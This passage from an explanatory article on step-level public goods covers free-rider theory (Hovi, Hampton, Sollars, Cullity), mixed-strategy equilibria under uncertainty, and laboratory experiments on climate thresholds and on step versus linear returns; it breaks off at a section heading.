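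For lumpy goods, Hovi's classification depends on the number of contributors needed, as in the three cases above. Rivalry still matters if a group is large. Suppose a good with k = 3 is worth 150 tokens, which the members must divide. Among five people, each share is 30 tokens, so a decisive contributor gains. Among twenty, each share is 7.5, so even a decisive contributor loses 2.5 tokens. Nobody contributes, and the group forgoes a net gain of 120 tokens. This is not a prisoner's dilemma either, since all twenty would lose if they all contributed. To obtain the gain, the group would need to compensate the three who contribute.

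The way members share the cost can bring the prisoner's dilemma back. Hovi imagines fishermen who want a lighthouse and agree to split its cost equally among all who sign up. Suppose there are five of them, the lighthouse costs 40 and it is worth 30 to each. A fisherman who signs up alone loses 10. If someone else has signed up, the lighthouse will be built anyway, so he would only be adding to his own costs by signing up too. Each fisherman does best by staying out whatever the others do, yet each would gain 22 if all five signed up.

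In the linear game, splitting a fixed cost made universal contribution an equilibrium. Here it does the opposite, because only the first signature can be decisive and the first signer expects to pay the whole bill. If the lighthouse cost 20 instead, a fisherman would be willing to pay for it alone, and the game would be a volunteer's dilemma. If the fishermen agreed to build only after all five had signed, every signature would be decisive and the game would be an assurance game. The type of game a one-step good creates therefore also depends on who pays if too few or too many people sign.

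Unequal interests can determine who contributes. If the dock held one strong swimmer, who would find the rescue easy, and four people who would never jump in, the only equilibrium would be for the swimmer to go. Similarly, in Hovi's model of a military alliance between one large country and two small ones, the only equilibrium is for the large country to provide the defence while its allies contribute nothing.

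### Hampton and Sollars on the battle of the sexes

Hampton (1987), in *Free-Rider Problems in the Production of Collective Goods*, also objected to equating free-rider problems with the prisoner's dilemma. According to Sollars, Hampton argued that producing a step good instead has the structure of a battle of the sexes. In that game, a couple need to coordinate on how to spend the evening. One prefers a concert and the other a football match, but both would rather go to either event together than split up. Hampton inferred that players can reach a good outcome more easily in this game than in chicken or the prisoner's dilemma, and that free riding on step goods is therefore less tempting than other writers had supposed.

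Hampton's argument can be reconstructed with the five-person example, though the numbers are not Hampton's. With k = 3, everyone prefers any of the ten successful trios to no good at all, but each person prefers a trio that leaves them out. Once a trio has formed, nobody would gain if any one person acted differently. All five lose if a contributor quits, and if a free rider joins, the joiner loses 10 tokens while the other four are unaffected. Philosophers call such an outcome a coordination equilibrium. It is stronger than a Nash equilibrium, which requires only that no player would gain by changing their own choice.

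Sollars replied in 2003 that Hampton had not specified a condition that clearly distinguishes these cases from chicken. In chicken, a driver who swerves is better off if the other driver swerves too. The missing condition must therefore concern how an unneeded contribution affects the people already contributing.

With k = 1, a lone contributor gets 30 and a free rider gets 40. Let x be what each of two contributors gets:

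- If x is between 30 and 40, the first contributor is glad of company, and the game is chicken.
- If x is below 30, perhaps because two rescuers get in each other's way, both would prefer that only one of them had contributed, and the game is a battle of the sexes.
- If x is exactly 30, as it is when contributions are fixed and extra ones are wasted, the game is on the border between them. It has coordination equilibria, but only because the first contributor doesn't care what the second does.

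A small change in the rules can turn the game into chicken. In Weesie and Franzen's version of the volunteer's dilemma, volunteers split the cost, and *Quantum Volunteer's Dilemma* (2024) notes that with two players this game is chicken. In the five-person example, splitting the cost of 10 makes x equal to 35. Real step goods also differ in whether an extra contributor reduces the others' costs. An extra supporter at a committee meeting does nothing for those who have already made the trip, but an extra neighbour clearing snow from a shared road leaves less for the others to shovel.

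Hampton's argument therefore fails because a good that comes in one lump does not always make the game a battle of the sexes, and Sollars was right to ask for a further condition. The conclusion about temptation also fails. When three others already contribute to a good that needs three, joining them costs 10 tokens if contributions are fixed, but only 7.5 if the contributors split a total cost of 30. By this measure, free riding is more tempting in the fixed-contribution version, which has coordination equilibria, than in the cost-sharing version, which resembles chicken. A contributor who quits a successful group of three loses 20 tokens in both versions, so the agreement is equally stable against a single defection.

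Hampton's conclusion holds only as a comparison with the prisoner's dilemma, because in a step-level game a member who knows their contribution is decisive wants to make it. Coordination equilibria may also reduce resentment once members have settled who pays, since the contributors have no financial reason to press free riders to join.

### Free riding without a dominant strategy

Whether the battle of the sexes is a coordination problem depends on the definition. Sollars calls it a coordination game. Cullity (2025), in *Notes to The Free Rider Problem*, calls it a collective action problem because the players' interests conflict, whereas players in a coordination problem only lack information. By that standard, only the game with k = 5 is a coordination problem. With k = 1 or k = 3, the members disagree about who should contribute, even if they all know the payoffs.

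Cullity's main entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a free rider problem as a collective action problem in which each person's incentive not to contribute jeopardises the efficient production of a good. Under this definition, not contributing need not be a dominant strategy. If millions of people pay for a police force, one person may prefer to enjoy its protection without paying, but the same person might gladly join a local vigilante group if there were no police. Because their best choice depends on what others do, this is not a prisoner's dilemma, but funding the police is still a free rider problem.

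The same reasoning applies to a step-level good. A member who would pay if they were decisive still prefers that others pay, and too many members may act on that preference. Cullity says that chicken is not a free rider problem, whereas Hampton deliberately used "free rider problem" for all the problems that arise when people take advantage of others' willingness to contribute. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because some games of chicken involve producing a good together. Two drivers on a collision course are not doing this, but when five people on a dock fail to carry out a rescue because each waits for another, the failure fits Cullity's definition. Cullity also insists that a free rider problem happens to actual people, and so cannot be identified with any one game.

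With a single step, the best outcome for the group can include free riders, because a good that needs three contributors gains nothing from a fourth. In a group of five, two people can stay out without harm, but the group loses the good if more than two stay out, each hoping that others will contribute.

Resentment can also stop people from contributing, even when they would gain by it. Cullity describes an aversion to being a "sucker" on whose contributions others ride. A decisive supporter who stays away from the committee meeting because two others would get 40 tokens gives up 20 tokens of their own, and the proposal fails. With k = 5 this motive doesn't arise, because nobody can benefit from another member's contribution without making one.

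## What happens when nobody knows whether their contribution is decisive?

A player who knows how many others will contribute can compare the next increment with the cost. Most people who give to a campaign or consider turning up for a vote don't know this. They can only estimate the chance that their own contribution will complete the step, and a self-interested player should contribute when:

benefit × probability of being decisive > cost

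The benefit is what the finished good is worth to the individual player. In the five-person example, a good worth 30 tokens justifies a cost of 10 only if the chance of being decisive is above one third. Bolle and Spiller (2016), in *Not efficient but payoff dominant*, credit the economist Anthony Downs with stating this rule in words in 1957, for the decision whether to vote.

### Uncertainty about the other players

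Palfrey and Rosenthal used the rule to find equilibria in which no player knows what the others will do. Suppose at least three of the five players must contribute to provide the good, and each contributes with the same probability p. A player is decisive when exactly two of the other four contribute. Those four form six possible pairs, and each pair has probability p²(1 − p)² of being the only contributors among the four, so the probability of being decisive is 6p²(1 − p)².

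Choosing at random with fixed probabilities is called a mixed strategy. Players are willing to do it only if contributing and keeping pay equally well on average, because otherwise they would always pick the better one. In equilibrium, then, the benefit times the probability of being decisive must equal the cost:

30 × 6p²(1 − p)² = 10

This equation has two solutions, p ≈ 0.38 and p ≈ 0.62. They also apply when individuals don't randomize. If 62% of a population always contributes, 38% never does, and strangers meet in groups of five, each player is in the same position as if everyone contributed with probability 0.62.

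In one equilibrium, each player contributes 62% of the time, the group gets the good about 72% of the time, and players average 25 tokens. In a second, each contributes 38% of the time, the group gets the good about 28% of the time, and players average 15. In a third, nobody contributes and everyone keeps 10. If the five could agree on which three would contribute, they would average 34. Even in the better mixed equilibrium, too few people contribute in 28% of cases and more than needed contribute in another 37%. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, concentrate on the better mixed equilibrium, partly because it is stable and the other mixed one is not.

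Sometimes there is no mixed equilibrium. The chance of being decisive is at most 37.5%, which occurs when the others contribute half the time. If the good were worth 26 tokens to each player instead of 30, a contribution would return at most 9.75 tokens on average, less than it costs. Players who could not tell who was going to contribute would then all keep their tokens, although any three of them would gain from contributing together.

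Palfrey and Rosenthal also considered a rule that returns contributions when the group misses the threshold. The refund removes the risk of a wasted contribution, but players can still hope that others will pay. Palfrey and Rosenthal showed that each mixed equilibrium without refunds has a counterpart with refunds in which more people contribute on average. In the example, a contributor now pays only if at least two others contribute. The probability of contributing in the better equilibrium rises from 62% to two thirds, and the group gets the good 79% of the time instead of 72%.

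### What happens as groups grow

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) studied the case in which one contributor is enough, so a player is decisive when nobody else volunteers. With N players and the same payoffs as before, the equilibrium condition is 30 × (1 − p)^(N−1) = 10. Each player therefore faces a one-in-three chance that nobody else will volunteer, whatever the size of the group. If the chance were lower, nobody would be willing to volunteer.

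The group fails when nobody volunteers. Among five people, each volunteers 24% of the time and the group fails about 25% of the time. Among ten, each volunteers 11% of the time and the group fails 30% of the time. As the group grows, each person's chance of volunteering shrinks toward zero, and the failure rate approaches one third. Diekmann connected this pattern to diffusion of responsibility, which is what the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané called bystanders' tendency to leave helping to one another. He also noted that players do poorly in the mixed equilibrium. Each averages 30 tokens, the same as they would get by always volunteering, so the chance to free ride gains them nothing.

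Nöldeke and Peña proved that when a good needs more than one contributor, larger groups have a lower chance of success and a lower average payoff in the best equilibrium of this type. The decline can be much steeper than in the volunteer's dilemma. The table shows how often groups of different sizes get the good in that equilibrium, with the benefit still 30 and the cost 10.

| Group size | Good needs one contributor | Good needs three contributors |
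|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 100% |
| 4 | 77% | 88% |
| 5 | 75% | 72% |
| 6 | 73% | 58% |
| 7 | 72% | 0% |

Contributions collapse in groups of seven because a player's chance of being decisive is then at most 32.9%, just below the one third needed to make contributing worthwhile. If the good were worth more than about 37 tokens to each player, groups of any size could sustain some contributions, though larger groups would still succeed less often.

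That calculation holds the threshold at three. If the threshold instead grows in proportion to the group, the mixed equilibria eventually disappear whatever the good is worth, as Palfrey and Rosenthal argued. For example, when a group of ten needs six contributors, each person has at most a 26% chance of being decisive.

Nöldeke and Peña present these results as support for Olson's claim that larger groups do worse, but the results depend on the assumption that players cannot tell one another apart and so all follow the same strategy. Without it, three specific people in a group of seven can still provide the good, and each of them would lose by quitting. Groups that meet repeatedly can also use past behavior to settle who contributes.

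### How closely people follow the mixed equilibria

Bolle and Spiller tested the theory with 160 people in groups of four. Contributing cost 40% of what the good was worth to the contributor. Everyone played eight rounds at each threshold from one to four, and the experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round so that no fixed set of contributors could form. Half the participants played this game, and the table compares their contribution rates with the best equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy. The lower observed figure is for players with small stakes, and the higher one is for players with stakes twice as large.

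| Contributors needed, out of four | Predicted rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 35–37% |
| 2 | 46% | 49–56% |
| 3 | just over 75% | 61–63% |
| 4 | 100% | 74–81% |

As predicted, people contributed more when the good needed more contributors, and doubling both the cost and the benefit made little difference except when all four had to contribute. But contribution rates rose less steeply with the threshold than predicted. When one volunteer is enough, four people who each volunteer at the observed rate of 36% would produce the good 83% of the time, compared with 70% in equilibrium. When three are needed, the observed rate would produce it only about half the time, compared with more than three quarters in equilibrium.

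Participants also differed in ways that the averages don't show. In about 40% of cases, a participant contributed either in all eight rounds at a given threshold or in none. Bolle and Spiller fitted a model in which people follow one of several rules, and estimated that about half the participants followed the best symmetric equilibrium in the later rounds. Almost nobody seemed to aim for the arrangement that would have earned the group most, in which only the people with the lowest costs contribute and the rest free ride, but strangers would have found that hard to organise. People were also more likely to contribute if their choice had been decisive in the previous round, even though their partners had changed.

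The other half of the participants played the reverse game, in which contributing earned the contributor money but caused everyone a larger loss if enough people did it. Their behaviour nearly mirrored the first group's, as the theory implies.

The evidence on group size is less favourable to the theory. Bolle and Spiller report that in volunteer's dilemma experiments, the chance that somebody volunteers does not fall as groups get larger. *Procedurally Rational Volunteers* makes the same objection to Diekmann's prediction that it would fall, and argues that a model of players who are not perfectly rational fits the evidence better.

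People may misjudge how much their contribution matters. In *Illusions of efficacy*, Norbert Kerr (1989) found that people in larger groups felt less able to affect the outcome of a social dilemma, even when their contribution was no less likely to matter. This feeling is a poor guide because a larger group can make a contribution more likely to be decisive. Suppose a good needs two contributors and each of the other members has a 20% chance of contributing. A contributor is decisive 32% of the time in a group of three and 41% of the time in a group of five, because more people might supply the other contribution.

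### Uncertainty about the threshold

Players may also be unsure where the step is. Suppose the five players know what the others will do, but the threshold is equally likely to be any number of contributors from one to five. Each additional contributor then raises the chance of getting the good by a fifth, which is worth 6 tokens to each member. This expected gain is the same as in the linear game, so nobody contributes, even though the good is still all-or-nothing.

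A coordination equilibrium can survive if the players have a better idea of the threshold. Suppose the threshold is three with probability 1/2, and two or four with probability 1/4 each. The expected increments are then 0, 7.5, 15, 7.5 and 0. The third contributor still gains 5 tokens on average, so three contributors are an equilibrium, as they were when everyone knew that the threshold was three. But the group now gets the good only three quarters of the time. A fourth contributor would make it certain, which would be worth 37.5 tokens to the group but only 7.5 to the person paying 10. This is a social dilemma, which the game did not have when the threshold was known.

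Suppose the good is worth r to each member and contributing costs c. By the increment rule, having j people contribute is an equilibrium if the probability that the threshold is exactly j is at least c/r and the probability that it is exactly j + 1 is at most c/r. In the example c/r is one third, so nobody is willing to contribute if the threshold is equally likely to be any of more than three values. A player who is unsure about both the threshold and the others' choices gains by contributing if the probability that the others end up exactly one contribution short, summed over all possible thresholds, exceeds c/r.

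A little uncertainty about the threshold can raise contributions when the good is very valuable and lower them when it is only moderately valuable. If the good were worth 60 tokens to each member, the probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 would mean that the first five contributions add 0, 15, 30, 15 and 0 tokens to its expected value for each member. Four people would then contribute in equilibrium, one more than if they knew that the threshold was three, because the fourth would contribute in case the threshold was higher. If the good were worth only 15 tokens, the largest expected increment would be 7.5 and nobody would contribute, although three people would if they knew that the threshold was three.

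In *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* (1990), Shmuel Nitzan and Richard Romano let players give any amount. They found that often, every equilibrium provides too little of the good. With some probability distributions this happens with arbitrarily little uncertainty, and with enough uncertainty it always happens. Their example is a firm that fights a court case without knowing how much spending will win it. In *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods*, Barbieri and Malueg (2014) explain that the probability of getting the good plays the same role as the amount produced of an ordinary continuous good, as in the example of the threatened school.

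### Climate thresholds in the laboratory

Climate change has become the main setting for experiments on uncertain steps, because warming may push ice sheets or ocean currents past tipping points whose position nobody knows exactly. The public good in these experiments is avoiding a disaster.

Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) introduced the basic design in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Each of six players received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account in each of ten rounds. If the group reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they lost it all with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the treatment. Five of the ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, one of ten at 50%, and none at 10%.

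Every player in this experiment knew the threshold, but the value of reaching it varied with the risk of disaster. Suppose the other five players have put in €100 in total. A player who adds the last €20 keeps €20 for certain. A player who gives nothing keeps €40 if the disaster does not happen, which is worth €4 on average at a risk of 90%, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. A decisive contribution is therefore clearly worthwhile only at 90%. Even at that risk, half the groups failed, because giving nothing is also an equilibrium.

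A player who is unsure how bad the disaster will be can use its average size in the same calculation. Uncertainty about where the threshold lies cannot be averaged in this way, because the range of possible positions reduces the effect of each contribution. Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, found that uncertainty about the damage leaves the results unchanged for treaties between countries, but uncertainty about the threshold typically makes coordination collapse. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found the same contrast in an experiment.

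Social psychologists had already found similar results with more ordinary public goods. In the work reviewed in *Social Dilemmas* (Kerr, 2012), a wider range of possible thresholds reduced cooperation whether people contributed simultaneously or in turn. Uncertainty about the value of the good had little effect, as long as the average member could not lose money once the group had secured it.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) calculated how uncertain a threshold can be before collective action fails, then tested the result on 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Each chip bought paid every group member €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. A group could buy only 100 of the cheap chips, so to reach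 150 it needed at least 50 of the €1 chips.

An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range ten chips wide, each chip bought within that range cuts the chance of disaster by a tenth, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. If the range is twenty chips wide, the chip is worth only €0.75. The benefit equals the cost when the range is 15.8 chips wide, and with any wider range the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

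Students first proposed a group target and made non-binding pledges, and then bought their chips. The average threshold was 150 in every treatment.

| Threshold | What a chip within the range saves its buyer | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 if decisive | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
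| 135–165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six remaining groups in the 145–155 treatment each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. With the three wider ranges, only one group reduced its risk at all, by 7%. The sharp change between ranges of ten and twenty chips matches the prediction well, though the experiment tested no range closer to 15.8. Purely self-interested players would have bought no chips at the wider ranges. Some participants still bought chips, but many stopped at the ten cheap ones or bought none.

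Each group in that experiment played for real only once and had the same information throughout. Real negotiators deal with one another for decades, and climate scientists may meanwhile narrow the range of possible thresholds by detecting early warning signs of a tipping point. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether such a warning could help a group that began with great uncertainty reach its threshold. The experiment used Milinski's ten-round design with 240 people in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and was certain to lose 90% of any remaining money if the group fell short. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. In round six, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected announcement that narrowed the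 range to $84–156 or to $108–132.

| What groups knew | Average total given | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 40% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 70% |

The narrow warning raised contributions in the second half of the game to about the level of groups that had known the threshold from the start, while the wide one had no reliable effect. The rise from 30% to 70% of groups is large but not statistically significant, since there were only ten groups per treatment. Only two of the ten groups given the narrow warning reached $132, the amount that would have ruled out disaster, although this required just $22 from each player.

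Groups facing the widest threshold range gave far more than self-interest would justify. Each dollar reduced the chance of disaster by 1/240, which was worth at most 15 cents to the giver, and Hurlstone and colleagues put the equilibrium total at about $11. The groups gave $101 on average, close to the $107 that would have been best for them collectively. Hurlstone and colleagues' review of earlier work also reports that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none. An uncertain threshold is therefore worse for cooperation than a known one, but people do not treat it like a linear game, even where the expected returns are nearly the same.

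Players in all these games at least knew the odds, but nobody can give a government precise odds for a tipping point. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reviews experiments that also withheld the odds. Some found that groups did worse than when they knew the odds, and others found no significant difference.

### The ethical version

Philosophers use the same arithmetic to ask whether one person's purchase can do any harm when producers respond only to large changes in demand. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan imagines a butcher who orders chickens in batches of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for another 25 birds, so a customer who has no idea where the count stands causes one extra chicken to be ordered on average. The expected effect of one purchase therefore equals the average effect of all of them. Mark Budolfson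 replied in *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism and the Problem with the Expected Consequences Response* (2019) that this equality depends on how thresholds and purchases are actually distributed. Waste and spare stock in supply chains absorb small changes, and sales may stay reliably far from the level at which a supplier would change its orders. One customer's chance of triggering a change may then be much lower than one in 25, and the expected effect close to zero. Either position can hold in the five-person example, depending on the probabilities. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from one to five, every contribution has an expected effect of 6 tokens per member, which equals the average. If the probabilities are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 on two, three and four, the expected effect is 15 tokens per member for the third contributor and zero for the first and fifth. According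 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each vote in an election has the same expected value beforehand. This is compatible with Budolfson's reply, because that shared value need not equal the total benefit divided by the number of votes.

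## Do people contribute more when returns come in a step?

Many people give something even when returns are linear and giving never increases their own earnings, so we can't tell from theory alone whether step or linear returns lead to larger contributions. A few experiments have compared the two. In some, people gave much more when returns came in a step, while others found no difference. Researchers also matched the two kinds of returns in different ways, which makes the results hard to compare.

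### Three firms on a lake

*Steady steps versus sudden shifts* (Kas, Hardisty and Handgraaf, 2021) compared linear and step-level returns with 120 people at the University of British Columbia. Players in groups of three imagined that they owned firms on the shore of the same lake. In each round, each player chose how many of 30 pollution tokens to treat and how many to dump. The public good was a clean lake, so treating a token was equivalent to contributing one.

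Players paid $1 million in the game's currency for each token they treated. Under the linear rule, each dumped token cost the group $2 million, which the three players split equally. Under the step rule, the group paid nothing if it dumped 45 tokens or fewer, and $180 million if it dumped more, again split equally. Dumping all 90 tokens therefore cost the group $180 million under either rule.

In the linear game, treating a token costs $1 million and saves its owner only $0.67 million, so dumping everything is a dominant strategy. In the step game, a player whose partners treat 30 tokens between them can treat the other 15 for $15 million and avoid paying $60 million.

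The experimenters reshuffled the players after every block of 10 rounds, and most people played between 20 and 40 rounds. At the end, players received $15 minus 10 cents for every $50 million their firm had spent. In some groups, the three members had 20, 30 and 40 tokens instead of 30 each. The table gives regression estimates of what players did.

| Endowments | Tokens treated, linear | Tokens treated, step | Step rounds without a penalty, first block | Step rounds without a penalty, fourth block |
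|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 12% | 35% | 39% | 63% |
| Unequal | 19% | 30% | 48% | 13% |

With equal endowments, players treated 23 percentage points more of their tokens in the step game. They still averaged less than the 50% needed to avoid the penalty, and groups avoided it in only about half the rounds. They must have treated at least half of their tokens in those rounds, so they can have treated at most about a fifth in the rest, which achieved nothing. Even so, at these averages a round cost each player about $40 million in the step game and $56 million in the linear game, compared with $60 million if everybody had dumped everything.

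The advantage was smaller with unequal endowments, but the difference was not statistically significant. The drop to 13% is also uncertain because only six groups with unequal endowments reached the final blocks of the step game.

The linear players gave unusually little. Kas and colleagues cite a 2003 meta-analysis by Jennifer Zelmer in which people contributed 38% on average in repeated linear public goods games, slightly more than the 35% Kas and colleagues observed with a step. They had set the threshold at 50% because they expected a step to help only if it required more than people would give anyway. With a lower threshold, they reasoned, some altruistic players might give less than in a linear game, since contributions past the threshold add nothing.

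### Self-interest or a target to aim at

Kas and colleagues had two explanations for why a step might raise contributions. It might appeal to the self-interest of decisive players, and it might give players a reference point, because a threshold of 45 tokens for three people suggests that 15 each is fair.

To test the first explanation, they checked whether players treated more than half of their tokens when, judging by the previous round, the group would otherwise have missed the target. In the step game, players were about 9 percentage points more likely to treat that many if their extra tokens would have been decisive. In the linear game, where 45 tokens had no special importance, the difference was about 2 points and not statistically significant. This fits Bolle and Spiller's finding that people contributed more after a round in which their choice had been decisive. But a decisive player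 also saves each partner $60 million, so a player who cared only about the partners would respond the same way. The test therefore shows that people react to being decisive, but it doesn't show that they do so out of self-interest.

If the reference point mattered, members of the same step group should have chosen more similar amounts than members of a linear group. Kas and colleagues found that the amounts varied at least as much, so they rejected this explanation. They may have been too hasty, because linear players treated so few tokens that many must have been near zero, which leaves little room for variation. Abele and Stasser report that in experiments like their three-person example, where a threshold of nine divides evenly, participants usually give three tokens each, with little variation.

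In a second study, all 129 participants played a step game in groups of three. To avoid a penalty, some groups had to treat at least 45 tokens and others at least 44, which three people cannot divide equally. The experimenters paid participants for their average round, because people in the first study lost money by playing more rounds and so had a reason to play slowly. Players treated between 36% and 39% of their tokens in every condition. Groups with equal endowments and the 45-token threshold avoided the penalty in a little under half of their rounds, and no other condition differed reliably from this.

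Kas and colleagues concluded that an ambiguous threshold does not reduce cooperation. Their test was mild, because two players could treat 15 tokens and the third 14, which left only $1 million to disagree about. The second study had no linear groups, so when the researchers estimated a 22-percentage-point advantage for the step across both studies, they compared all the step players with the linear players from the first.

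### When do a step and a line offer the same incentive?

Step returns cannot match linear returns at every level of contributions, so an experimenter comparing the two has to choose which features to hold constant. The table gives the value of the good to each member under three such choices, using the five-person example in which each contribution costs 10 tokens.

| Number who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Third contributor's net gain |
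|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | −4 |
| Step worth the line's maximum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Step worth what the line gives at three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 8 |
| Line that pays nothing below three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 8 |

Kas and colleagues used the most generous of these steps, the one worth the line's maximum. Treating 45 tokens would have saved a linear group $90 million and a step group $180 million, so each dollar spent on treatment returned $2 to the group on the line and $4 at the threshold. A step with a $90 million penalty would have matched the line at that point, and a player who treated 15 decisive tokens would have gained $15 million instead of $45 million.

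This matters because people give more when the return on giving is higher, even if the giver still loses money. In the 1984 linear experiment by Isaac, Walker and Thomas, contributions averaged 26% when the MPCR was 0.3 and 58% when it was 0.75. Some of the 23-point gap may therefore come from the higher return in the step groups.

The other two ways of matching avoid this problem. In 1989 Mark Isaac, David Schmidtz and James Walker used a linear game in which the pot paid nothing if contributions fell below a threshold, as in the last row of the table. Raising the threshold can only make the payoffs worse, because the pot then pays nothing over a wider range of contributions. Contributions nevertheless rose with the threshold, so the threshold itself must have caused the increase. The increase disappeared as the players repeated the game, and by the end groups mostly missed the threshold.

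*VCM or PPM?* (Rondeau, Poe and Schulze, 2005) compared a linear good and a step good that were worth the same once the group reached a target of $100 or $250. The linear good paid a constant return on each dollar up to the target and nothing on any dollar after that. The laboratory comparison used 621 economics students, who received between $10 and $20 each and knew that the completed good was worth some amount between $1 and $14 to them. They knew their group was large but not its exact size. Most decided once, and none learned the results before deciding.

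The students knew neither the size of their group nor what the good was worth to others, so the researchers could combine their decisions into many simulated groups. They formed 215,000 pairs of groups of 24 to 66 members. In each pair, one group had linear returns and the other had step returns, and the members valued the good equally. The target was always $250.

On average, step groups gave 77% of what the good was worth to them, and line groups gave 49%. The step group gave less than the line group in only about 2% of pairs. For every extra dollar the good was worth to them, people gave 44 cents more under the step and 17 cents more under the line.

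Larger contributions did not always mean a better result. When the good was worth more than it cost, the step groups missed the target 31% of the time. They failed 96% of the time when its value was less than 1.05 times its cost, but only 16% of the time when it was around 1.5 times. The step groups captured 88% of the possible gains overall, compared with 48% for the line groups. But a line group that falls short still gets part of the good, while a step group gets none, and for goods worth between 1 and 1.4 times their cost, the line groups gained an average of about $31 per group while the step groups gained $21.

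A small field test showed the same trade-off. Rondeau and colleagues asked 20 Cornell University alumni to pledge money for a $1,000 student research award. Each made one pledge under a linear rule, which awarded whatever the group raised, and another under a step rule, which required the full $1,000. A coin toss decided which pledges would count. The alumni pledged a total of $751 under the linear rule and $941 under the step rule. The coin selected the linear rule, and a student received an award. Under the step rule, there would have been no award because the pledges were $59 short.

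In these experiments, groups with step returns also had a money-back guarantee, and any surplus went back to the contributors. Groups with linear returns had neither, so part of the difference in contributions may come from the refunds rather than the shape of the returns.

### Earlier comparisons

At least four groups, including Rondeau and colleagues, had published direct empirical comparisons of linear and step-level dilemmas when Kas and colleagues wrote that they knew of none.

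Marwell and Ames (1981) summarised the oldest comparison in *Economists free ride, does anyone else?*. It comes from a follow-up study in which they removed the jump from their payoffs. High-school students in Madison, Wisconsin, each decided once, by telephone, how to divide 225 tokens worth one cent each. Marwell and Ames told them that their group had 80 members, although the real groups had four. Students gave an average of 112.8 tokens with the jump at 8,000 tokens and 113 without it, almost exactly half of their endowment in both cases. No group of 80 existed, so there is no real success rate, but 80 people giving 112.8 tokens each would have contributed 9,024, enough to reach the jump.

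In the version without a jump, Marwell and Ames had the good grow in nine small steps to make the payoffs easier to understand. Each step took 2,000 tokens and was worth 55 cents to every member. Abele and Stasser say that small steps like these blur the difference between linear and step-level games.

The size of the supposed group is probably a more important reason for the identical results. The jump was worth $3.32 to each member, so giving 100 tokens made sense for a self-interested student only if the chance of being decisive was above 30%. A student who thought the others' total was equally likely to be anywhere within 1,000 tokens of the jump would have put that chance at 5%, so the jump gave such a student hardly more reason to contribute than the staircase did. In a group of three that plays many rounds, a player is decisive much more often and can see this from the results.

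*Free Riding with Discrete and Continuous Public Goods* (Asch, Gigliotti and Polito, 1993) compared a linear good, with an MPCR of 0.3, to a step-level good. People gave similar amounts to both, and gave less the longer they played. They earned more from the linear good, as expected if some groups fell short of the step and lost what they had given. Rondeau and colleagues point out that these players had endowments smaller than the good was worth to them. Nobody could give the full value, so the design may have hidden a difference that would appear if people could give more.

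According to Abele and Stasser, Gary Bornstein's 1992 experiment did find that more people contributed when the good came in a step. The participants were in groups of three that competed against other groups of three. Letting group members talk beforehand also increased contributions more in the step game, as one would expect if that game is a coordination problem, which people can settle by talking. But most public goods games don't have a rival group to beat.

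The experiments suggest that a step raises contributions mainly when players have a realistic chance of being decisive or are sure of a refund. Estimates of the increase range from zero to 28 percentage points, and the larger ones come from designs in which the step was also a better or safer deal than linear returns, so the experiments don't support a general figure.

### Why larger groups give less in some experiments and more in others

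Researchers often explain conflicting results by group size, but the experiments on group size also conflict. Kerr found that participants felt less effective in larger groups, and in one experiment they also contributed less. But Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) reported in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* that groups of 40 and 100 provided a good more efficiently than groups of 4 and 10.

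Abele and Stasser note that Kerr used a step-level game and Isaac and colleagues used a linear one, but they warn against concluding that this difference explains the conflict between the studies' results. Kerr's participants played once and either gave $10 or kept it, and everyone got $20 if enough people gave. Isaac and colleagues' participants could give any part of 50 tokens and played 10 rounds. Isaac and colleagues also paid people in the largest groups with extra course credit, and each round lasted several days.

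A larger group raises the total benefit of a contribution in a linear game, but not necessarily in a step game. With an MPCR of 0.3, each token contributed produces 1.2 tokens for a group of 4 and 30 tokens for a group of 100, so anyone who cares about the others has much more reason to give in the larger group. If a step instead needs half the members to give $10 each and is worth $20 to every member, each dollar needed produces $4 for the group, whether it has 4 members or 100. Each member's chance of being decisive also usually shrinks as the group grows.

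The linear results fit this account only in part. *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, a later paper that reviews them, reports that larger groups did better at an MPCR of 0.3 but that group size made no significant difference at 0.75. Yet at 0.75 the group's total return also grows with every new member. Small groups may already give so much at that rate that there is less room for improvement.

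### Returns that rise and then flatten

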